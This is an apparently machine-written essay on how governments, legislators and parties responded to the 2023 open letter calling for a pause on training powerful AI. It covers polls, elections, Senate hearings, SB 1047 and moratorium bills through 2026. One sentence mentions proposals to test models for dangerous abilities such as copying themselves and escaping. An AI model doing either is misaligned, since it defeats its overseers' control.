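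Neither the British election in July 2024 nor the American one in November gave voters a choice about a pause. In Britain the parties fought mainly over living costs, taxes, the health service and immigration. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but that was a minor part of its campaign. In her September debate with Donald Trump, Kamala Harris described AI as a race that America had to win against China. The AI story that most directly concerned the American election was fake content, such as the robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January primary.

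Two years later, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) still described the coming midterms as the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race.

Low salience was partly a result of this silence. Voters have little reason to rank an issue highly when candidates don't disagree about it, and that low ranking gives candidates little reason to raise it. The Gallup figures show that politicians faced no pressure over AI in 2024, but not how voters would have reacted if a major candidate had campaigned for a pause.

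### Worried voters without a party

By autumn 2026 AI was far more prominent, but voters who wanted it to slow down still had no obvious party to support. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, a gap within the poll's margin of error. The most common answer, given by 39%, was that neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

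Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents in the same poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. It also notes that he had argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Yet a New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small edge over Democrats on AI (Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

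Voters also disagreed about who should oversee AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, in which eight in ten wanted a careful approach, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude that most voters would not blame Congress for failing to act.

### What the 2026 midterms showed

The 2026 midterms came after the period when the 2023 letter might have led to a pause, but they are a useful test because AI was much harder to ignore by then. Voters still put other issues first. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which left at most about three in ten for everything else. In Gallup's October survey, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were the top issues (Saad, 2026,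 *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the reasons people gave for their vote (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in its exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The results differ mostly because a voter can give only one main reason for a vote but can count many things as major factors. Cygnal's figure is the better guide to how many people voted mainly on AI, but the CBS figure suggests that many more noticed what candidates said about data centres.

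Voters opposed data centres far more forcefully when they could decide on them directly, without choosing between parties. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Most Republicans told CBS they did not want a new data centre nearby, but in races for office they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Few of them seem to have been willing to punish their party over the issue.

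This opposition could still have decided close races. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Most voters who opposed the centres did back Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway, so their votes alone do not prove that the anger helped.

Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million on the election, and their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of this was not AI money, since crypto groups accounted for $170 million of it (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*). But the AI groups also did badly, and most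 of the Republicans they supported lost (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

These losses suggest that a politician could oppose the AI industry in 2026 and survive. They are weaker evidence about 2023, because Leading the Future, the network of AI super PACs supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Silicon Valley investors, launched only in August 2025. Fear of its advertising therefore can't explain why politicians did not take up a pause in the two years after the letter, although ordinary lobbying might.

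### Could salience have risen in time?

Public attention to an issue can rise and fall within weeks. In Gallup's surveys, the share naming guns as the country's most important problem rose from 1% in August 2024 to 5% in September, when a shooting at Apalachee High School in Georgia killed four people. By October it had fallen below 0.5%. A serious accident with an AI model might have produced a similar jump, but if attention had faded as quickly, politicians would have had little time to act. After the much deadlier Sandy Hook shooting in 2012, the Senate took four months to vote on background checks, and the measure failed.

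Data centres show a slower way for voters' concerns about AI to influence politicians. They are visible and local, and people connect them with higher electricity bills and water use. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, said in Newsweek's post-election discussion that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Mamo thought they were responding to voters, though he had not seen their private polling. If he was right, politicians in both parties respond when enough voters care about some part of AI. But these voters were objecting to buildings near their homes. Most people would not see a training run in another state or connect it with their own bills, so a campaign against it would have found it harder to win their support.

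### Acting without public pressure

Low salience can also make a measure easier to pass. If few people base their vote on AI, a politician who supports a pause risks little at the next election, at least until voters notice its downsides. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argue in *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021) that American legislators cooperate best on subjects that get little attention, because neither party's voters are demanding a fight. A pause had one such advantage in 2023, since Democrats and Republicans supported it about equally.

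Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives reason to doubt that this would have been enough. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that business usually got the rules it wanted when voters paid no attention. Officials relied on companies for expertise, and nobody else lobbied as hard. Business lost much of this advantage once the public took an interest.

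The same was probably true of AI in 2023. Ministers and legislators could have supported a pause without angering many voters, but they depended on a few companies to explain what AI models could do, and those companies wanted to keep building them. Public indifference explains why voters did not force politicians to consider a pause, but not why so few politicians chose to consider one themselves. That choice depended on what they thought of the proposal and its alternatives.

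## How did governments and legislators answer the call for a pause in 2023?

Most officials said nothing in public about the open letter of March 2023. Some described AI policies their governments already had without saying whether they would support a pause. A smaller number, mainly American senators and defence officials, rejected a pause outright. No known reply from that year accepted one.

| Date in 2023 | Who replied | What they said | Kind of reply |
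|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | White House press secretary | Federal work on AI risks was already under way | Redirection |
| 17 April | British science department | Its new white paper was in line with the letter | Redirection |
| 17 April | British Foreign Office | Britain favoured working with international partners | Redirection |
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament | Powerful AI needed new rules and a summit | Redirection |
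| 19 April | Senator Mike Rounds | Pausing was the greater risk | Refusal |
| 3 and 24 May | John Sherman, Pentagon chief information officer | Adversaries would not stop | Refusal |
| 16 May | Senator Richard Blumenthal | "The world won't wait" | Refusal |
| 16 May | Senator Cory Booker | "There will be no pause" | Dismissal as unrealistic |
| 25 July | Senator Richard Blumenthal | He did not think a pause would happen | Dismissal as unrealistic |
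| 26 October | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak | Britain would not rush to regulate AI | Refusal of early regulation |

### Washington in the first weeks

The White House responded the day after the press reported the letter, when Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Joe Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it at the daily briefing. She said that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate the federal approach to AI, and that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had released in 2022, covered a number of the same issues (the exchange is in TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*). According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI.

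The Blueprint is a set of voluntary principles about matters such as biased algorithms and privacy. It did not address the main demand, because a company could have followed all the principles and still started a larger training run.

Members of Congress said even less. TechTarget reported that lawmakers generally did not acknowledge the letter, and that Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI's risks that month, had not commented on it. The report covers only the first few days after the letter, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers thought.

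Policy analysts in Washington were more willing to give reasons. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, told TechTarget that the letter would distract policymakers from making AI safe and shift the debate towards stopping it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution saw the letter as a warning, but thought governments should upgrade the laws and rules they were already working on. Most officials who redirected the question took much the same position as Meserole.

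Biden discussed AI with his science advisers on 4 April. He said companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and did not call for a pause. In July his administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. In October he signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share safety test results. The order gave officials information they would have needed to enforce a pause, but no power to stop a training run.

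### Two British departments, one sentence

British ministers could point to a new policy, the white paper on AI regulation they had published on 29 March, the day the letter made the news. In it they asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own sectors. Over the following months, ministers, including Camrose (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the white paper to answer a wide range of questions about AI.

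The next day an MP asked the science department whether it would respond to the letter. Paul Scully, a junior minister, replied on 17 April (Scully, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He began by saying that people had questioned whether some signatures were genuine, and that some researchers whose work the letter cited had raised concerns. He added that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". He then described the white paper, a planned central team to monitor AI risks, and a new taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. He presented this work as in line with the signatories' requests.

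Scully was right about much of this. Some early signatures were fake, and the signatories had named no particular government, which made it easier for each government to treat the demand as another government's responsibility. But he did not mention their request for a government moratorium.

On the same day, a member of the House of Lords asked what plans the government had to work with partners at the United Nations Security Council to pause advanced AI for six months. The exchange appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The Foreign Office, which also answered this question on 17 April, agreed that collaborating with international partners was fundamental, but did not mention the Security Council or a pause anywhere in its answer.

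The Foreign Office also noted that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government", the same words Scully had used that day. Two departments are unlikely to have chosen them independently, so officials had probably agreed on a line. That would mean someone in government had thought about how to respond to the letter, but not necessarily that anyone had studied whether to do what the signatories asked.

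The government gave similar answers to questions about the underlying danger. In May, a peer asked what assessment it had made of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Camrose, the minister responsible for AI in the Lords, replied by describing the white paper. When asked in June what the government was doing to create guardrails by the end of the year, he listed its five principles.

### Why Sunak would not rush

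By autumn the British government was speaking about AI much more seriously. On 26 October, a week before hosting the summit on frontier AI, Sunak warned in a speech at the Royal Society that humanity might lose control of the technology. He quoted the statement on extinction risk that company heads had signed in May. But he also said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

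The Future of Life Institute had used the same uncertainty to argue for a pause. If nobody understands a technology that might be catastrophic, a government can reasonably stop it until somebody does, or hold off on passing a law that might be badly designed. Sunak held off on legislation and set up an institute to test models while companies kept building them.

Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, defended this approach to a committee of MPs on 13 December. Computer Weekly's *No UK AI legislation until timing is right, says Donelan* reports that she expected every nation to have to legislate eventually, but thought acting too early could stifle innovation. She also said that legislation was slow, and that testing models let the government act sooner.

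The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether the government would keep its promise to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the white paper's five principles, a far milder measure than a pause. Donelan would not set a date, and when Clark asked how such a duty could stifle innovation, she did not answer directly. Ministers who hesitated to impose this duty on regulators were very unlikely to forbid companies to train their next models.

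### The Europeans had a bill to amend

Members of the European Parliament were better placed to act than politicians in Washington or London because they were already negotiating the AI Act, a binding EU-wide law. On 17 April, twelve members working on the bill published a response to the letter. They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservatives, and included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who jointly led the Parliament's work on the bill.

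The twelve noted the call for a six-month moratorium and shared some of the signatories' concerns, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". The technology news site TNW quoted them as calling the statements "unnecessarily alarmist", a harsher phrase that is not in the published text. They said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they generously took to be that powerful AI needed significant political attention, although the letter had demanded a pause.

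They made several requests of their own, none of which would have required a company to stop training a model. They wanted the AI Act to include rules for foundation models, and they wanted Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a global summit. They asked companies to be more open with regulators and to keep control of what they were building. They also invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to exercise restraint.

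These twelve politicians took the risks seriously and were still negotiating the text of a major AI law, yet they chose to regulate. Their choice is stronger evidence against the political viability of a pause than a press secretary's evasive answer. One reason for it may be that the AI Act was poorly suited to imposing an immediate pause. The Parliament agreed on its position only in June, and the law entered into force only in August 2024. A pause beginning in spring 2023 would have needed emergency legislation, which the twelve did not request.

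### Refusals on grounds of national security

The first clear refusals in the United States came from people concerned with defence. On 19 April, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on military uses of AI, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, objected to the letter, and TechTarget reports that he saw a pause as the greater risk. He worried that America's competitors would use the time to get ahead.

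According to Gizmodo Australia, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, argued that a pause in the United States could let China set the international rules for AI, including its ban on models that produce criticism of the government. Palantir sells software to the American military, so Sankar had a commercial reason to oppose a pause. Rounds also opposed a pause, but had no such commercial interest.

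On 3 May, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference that he did not support a six-month pause. "If we stop, guess who is not going to stop?" he asked, and answered that potential adversaries overseas would not (Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023)). He also suggested that a global halt would be virtually impossible. He and the department's head of AI shared the concerns about irresponsible uses of generative AI, but wanted faster work on tools to detect the threats (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023)).

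Three weeks later Sherman ruled out "taking a knee for six months", first for the Defense Department and then for the intelligence community (C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023)). He was answering a broader demand than the letter made, perhaps because news reports often described the proposal as a pause on "AI development". The letter's demand would have left nearly all military AI untouched. He still had a serious objection to this narrower version, because China could have kept training large models during an American pause. Whether it would have, and whether an agreement could have prevented it, is a separate question about enforcement.

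### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The most detailed official discussion of a pause took place at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who had signed the letter. The official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the pause came up only near the end of the almost three-hour hearing. Of the thirteen senators who attended, only Hawley, Blumenthal and Booker discussed it.

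By then the senators had spent most of the morning on other remedies. Altman had proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared this to licensing nuclear power plants. Altman also wanted models tested for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping, and audited by independent experts. Marcus wanted safety reviews like those for new medicines. Montgomery said in her opening statement that Congress did not have to "slam the brakes on innovation". She preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

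Hawley then listed the harms the witnesses had described, including lost jobs, invasion of privacy and manipulated elections. He noted that about a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development, and asked whether they were right.

Marcus first corrected the description of the letter, saying that about 27,000 people had signed it and that they wanted to stop only systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to OpenAI's latest model. When Hawley asked whether he endorsed the moratorium, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on deployment until developers had made a good case that their models were safe, but was not sure that training needed to stop. He worried most about companies releasing a product to 100 million people without any outside review.

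Altman thought the letter had the wrong frame, and said what mattered was a set of standards that a model had to pass before training, "not a calendar-clock pause". He did not know what would happen after a six-month pause, or whether another six months would follow. He expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and would need to pause, but said it had not yet seen a reason to. His position was close to a conditional pause, and he stated it four months before any company published a scaling framework.

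His objection identified a gap in the letter, although the signatories had said the pause was for writing safety protocols. Hawley raised a similar point with Montgomery, asking whether a pause would help people develop safety standards. She replied that she was not sure how practical a pause was, but that companies should certainly prioritize safety.

Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If so, a six-month pause beginning that day would have burdened the leading company very little and changed very little. As an easy first step, a senator could have asked OpenAI to commit publicly to that plan, but none did.

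Hawley had not said that he favoured a pause, and soon moved on to his own idea of letting people sue AI companies for harm. "The world won't wait," Blumenthal said, adding that scientists elsewhere were not going to pause while adversaries moved ahead. He supported safeguards, but said he would be "very, very worried" about a "flat stop sign".

Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, predicted that there would be no pause and said, "There's no enforcement body." Marcus agreed that a pause was not "a realistic thing in the world". He said he had signed the letter calling for one to draw attention to the problems and encourage more work on trustworthy AI.

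Booker's argument was partly circular. No enforcement body existed because Congress had not created one, and several senators at the same hearing wanted to create an agency that could take away a company's licence. Many of them were evidently willing to let the government stop an individual developer for breaking safety rules, but not to stop every leading developer at once before anyone had broken a rule.

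Licensing was also easier to support politically than a pause. Companies could keep working while Congress argued over the details, experts at the new agency would make the hard technical decisions, and OpenAI was asking for it. The hearing shows that senators preferred other proposals, including licensing, to a pause, but those proposals did not have enough support to become law in 2023.

The letter's supporters did little to make the case. The Future of Life Institute sent a memorandum dated the day before the hearing, and Blumenthal put it into the record. But the only signatory on the witness panel gave up the letter's central demand within a few minutes of questioning. An executive, a corporate privacy officer and the signatory all advised against pausing the next training run, or at least declined to recommend it.

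### Two signatories who did not ask for a pause

When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were prominent signatories. The third was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of that hearing contains only one spoken reference to pausing AI development. Blumenthal mentioned that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers to stop it.

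He then asked who America's main competitors were. Russell, who had visited China's leading AI institutions the month before, replied that the closest competitor was probably Britain. He thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China, where companies had mostly built inferior copies of American systems, although the Chinese government clearly intended to lead the world. This weakened the argument Blumenthal had used in May. If China was well behind, the United States could have paused for six months without losing its lead. Neither man drew that conclusion, and the discussion moved on to cooperation with allies.

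Hawley later asked each witness what one or two things Congress should do "right now". Russell wanted a regulatory agency and a rule requiring that models that behave unacceptably be taken off the market. Bengio wanted as much money spent on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei wanted a system of testing and auditing, and warned that the country would have "a really bad time" without some restraints by about 2025 or 2026.

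Bengio had come closest to asking for a halt earlier in the hearing, when he said that governments could stop companies from releasing more large models for anyone to download and modify. Companies could still have trained those models. Bengio and Russell may have kept quiet about a pause because they thought the senators would not listen, but whatever the reason, no senator had to argue against one.

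Blumenthal's aims were ambitious by the standards of Congress. He supported independent testing, licences for companies doing high-risk work, and an agency with real enforcement powers. In September he and Hawley published a framework for a law along these lines. He had called the seven companies' voluntary commitments to the White House a start, but dismissed them as unspecific and unenforceable. His refusal to consider a pause therefore did not come from indifference to the risks or loyalty to the industry.

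### Italy stopped a product

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there the next day. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. France and Spain also opened investigations, as TNW notes, but did not block the service.

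ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI published more information about its use of data, gave Europeans a way to object to their data being used in training, and added an age check for Italian users. OpenAI's laboratories in California could keep training models during the four weeks ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy.

The Italian order was almost the opposite of what the signatories wanted, because it restricted a product already on the market but not the training of new models.

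Italy could move quickly because it did not need a new law. European rules already allowed its data protection authority to restrict a company's use of personal data, and the authority was independent of ministers. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, publicly called its decision disproportionate but had no power to reverse it. No regulator had a comparable power to stop a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be too capable. The case shows that a government could take a popular AI service away from its users and withstand the complaints, but it is not evidence that one could have stopped OpenAI from building the next model.

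After Blumenthal warned the Senate hearing about foreign rivals, Marcus similarly distinguished research, which the country needed to keep up, from releasing a product to a huge number of people. A company could start with a million or ten million users and find the problems sooner. Limits on deployment would have eased much of the worry about China, since American laboratories could have kept working. But they would not have satisfied anyone who thought that training a powerful model was itself dangerous.

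### China, the United Nations and other governments

China's government also concentrated on products. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April and final ones in July. Providers of some public-facing services had to pass a security assessment, but the final rules did not apply to models not offered to the public in China. A Chinese company could therefore still train a more powerful model privately.

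UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, responded to the call for a pause on 30 March by urging governments to carry out the recommendation on AI ethics that its member states had adopted in 2021. The White House gave a similar answer that day. In early April, India's information technology ministry told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI, which made a moratorium there unlikely.

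The Security Council discussed AI on 18 July, three months after the Foreign Office had avoided the peer's question about it. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the council's first meeting on the subject but did not propose a pause. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, said that humans must keep the ability to stop AI at critical moments, but he was describing a safeguard for future emergencies rather than offering to suspend training.

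António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported a new international body to govern AI. He also wanted a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that could kill without human control, but he did not call for a ban on training general-purpose models. These examples are not a complete survey, because other governments may have replied to the letter in statements that attracted little notice abroad.

### Did any ministry study a pause?

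There is no known published document from 2023 in which a ministry assessed a pause as a policy option, with its costs, legal basis and likely effects. The clearest evidence of what officials did compare comes from Britain, where the science department published an impact assessment with the white paper. It covered four options, ranging from doing nothing to a central AI regulator with new legal requirements. None was a halt, but officials had finished the assessment before the letter became public, so it shows only that they had not considered the idea beforehand.

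The department came closer in October, before the summit, when it published a list of safety practices for companies. One was "responsible capability scaling", its name for scaling frameworks. Officials were therefore willing to recommend that companies voluntarily adopt a form of conditional pause, but the government did not propose to require one.

An unpublished study could still exist. British officials can refuse requests for papers about policymaking, and most files do not reach the National Archives for about 20 years. American agencies can also withhold internal deliberations. A short memo about the letter, written for a minister in April 2023, could easily have remained secret.

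Serious work on a moratorium would have been harder to hide than a few pages of early advice. Officials would have had to consult lawyers about their powers, ask companies about their training plans, and talk to allies about joining in. Companies would have had good reason to alert journalists, and a minister who lost the argument might have said so after leaving office. No such account is known. Ministers were also invited several times to say that they had examined a pause and found it unworkable, which would have been a stronger answer than pointing to a white paper. Since there is no record of them saying this, it is unlikely that a plan reached an advanced stage, though officials may have written some early advice.

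A secret memorandum would also have made a pause little more likely unless someone in office was prepared to argue for one. Hawley asked the most sympathetic questions of any legislator in these exchanges, but even he preferred lawsuits to a pause.

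## Did any major party or head of government take up a halt after 2023?

No major party in the United States or Britain promised a halt in the 2024 elections, and there is no record of a head of government asking for one in 2024 or 2025. Some legislators wanted limits on frontier AI, but most proposed milder measures than a pause on training. Bills to halt part of AI development did not reach Congress until 2026. That September, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown, and the president refused.

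### What the parties promised in 2024

Republicans gave AI one short paragraph in their July 2024 platform. They promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order of October 2023 and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Democrats defended Biden's approach, which combined public investment in AI with safeguards against misuse. The parties disagreed about how much developers should have to tell the government, but neither proposed stopping anyone from training a model.

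In Britain, Labour went furthest of the larger parties by promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. In the same manifesto it promised to remove planning barriers to new data centres, so it also wanted more of the computing power that frontier AI needs. The Conservatives offered more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, and the Liberal Democrats proposed a regulatory framework covering every sector. The Greens, who won four seats, came closest in spirit to a pause by calling for a "precautionary" approach to AI's risks, but they did not ask for one.

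Labour then won a majority of more than 170 seats, enough to pass almost any AI law it chose. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, it said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Meanwhile the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a plan to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Since Labour did not deliver the binding rules it had promised, even with that majority, a moratorium it had never promised had very little chance.

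### California's test of a weaker measure

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, shows how far a measure much milder than a halt could get. The bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and to be able to shut those models down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. A developer that complied could have kept training larger models.

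Polls on the bill varied far more with wording than polls on a pause had. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute found 59% of Californian voters in favour and 20% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Both sponsors had an interest in the result, and the Chamber's question resembled an advertisement more than a poll question. But voters would have heard similar advertisements in a real campaign over a pause, and no pollster who asked about a pause in 2023 had tested such hostile wording.

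OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After Wiener amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. Several Californian Democrats in Congress opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Ro Khanna, whose district covers part of Silicon Valley. State legislators passed it anyway in late August, by about three to one in each chamber.

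Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A training pause with a compute threshold would have been open to the same objection. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

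SB 1047 was a viable measure that failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it. Such a defeat normally leaves a sponsor, recorded votes and a veto message, as this one did, but nothing comparable exists for a pause. A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The two bills suggest that in 2024 and 2025 the limit of what California would enact lay somewhere between requiring developers to publish a safety plan and making them liable for a bad one, and a halt was well beyond that limit.

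### How the agenda moved in 2025

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order, including its requirement to report the largest training runs. Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump also told his agencies to draw up a plan to sustain American dominance in AI. They published the plan six months later, and it combined faster innovation with less federal scrutiny.

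In February 2025, France hosted the third of the international AI summits that Britain had begun in 2023. Vice-President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which did not call for a halt. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. British officials said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

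Sam Altman's message to the Senate changed too. In May 2023 he proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful models. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Lima-Strong's (2025) summary in *Transcript*. When senators asked about standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, he said, "I don't think we need it." He later supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

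Altman, the head of OpenAI, may have changed his mind or adapted to his audience. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the committee, opened the hearing by attacking Biden's order and European regulation, and said America had to beat China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, wanted technical standards, but also told the witnesses she was "all for winning". Whatever Altman's reason, a senator who wanted even a conditional pause could no longer quote him in support.

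### The moratorium that would have stopped laws

Congress spent months of 2025 considering a moratorium on state AI regulation, not on AI development. In May the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill, 215 to 214, with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The clause would not have limited what companies could train, and it would have prevented California from enforcing a law such as SB 1047 if Newsom had signed one.

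On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some senators who had supported the clause, including Cruz, voted against it once it was clear they had lost. Many of the others wanted to protect state laws on matters such as child safety and the imitation of musicians' voices. The vote shows that nearly all senators would let states regulate AI, but not that any of them would have supported a halt.

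Trump revived the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws in autumn 2025, but The Independent reported at the end of the year that Congress had still not acted on it. In December he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In Europe, too, the proposed pause was on regulation. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson, who may have been the only head of government to use the word "pause" publicly about AI that year, called in June for a pause on the EU's AI Act.

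### Who asked for limits, and what power did they have?

The strongest signs of uptake date from the last four months of 2025 and from 2026.

| Proposal | Date | What it would have stopped | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Release of very large models that the government had not tested | Two senators, later three |
| Statement on superintelligence | October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientists, celebrities and former officials |
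| British call for binding rules | December 2025 | Nothing directly | More than 100 MPs and peers |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | March 2026 | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres | One senator and ten representatives |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI temporarily | One senator and one representative |

The first of these bills came from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the Senate hearings of 2023. It would have required developers of the largest models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a guide to the bill, gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day of violation. This was close to a conditional pause on release, although companies could have kept training models.

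Hawley belonged to the majority party, so the bill had a better-placed sponsor than any proposal for an actual halt. But the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, where only one of the 28 members was a cosponsor. Its chairman, Cruz, had spent the year trying to reduce regulation, and a committee chairman can generally stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it.

The October 2025 superintelligence statement had famous signatories, but very few of them had any power to carry it out. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, both signed it. Their agreement showed that the idea appealed to people on both sides of American politics, though neither of them could introduce a bill or issue an order.

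In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI announced in December that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Labour had already promised roughly the same thing. The supporters included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. They could ask questions, amend bills and embarrass ministers, but none of them could have passed a bill without the government's help, because it controls most of the time for legislation.

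Also in December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centres. He spoke mostly about jobs and the power of billionaires, and The Independent quotes his warning that Republicans were leading American workers into danger. Three months later he introduced a bill, though he sat with the minority and could not get it through the Senate on his own.

### Sanders's data-centre bill

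On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. His office described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Senate lawyers had finished the draft the evening before. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes the open letter of March 2023, including its central demand that governments impose a moratorium, which had taken three years to reach the text of a bill.

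Unlike the letter, Sanders's draft would have banned building or upgrading any data centre used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Existing sites could have kept operating, so a company could have started a larger training run the next day on the chips it already had. The ban would have slowed AI development more and more as companies ran short of computing power.

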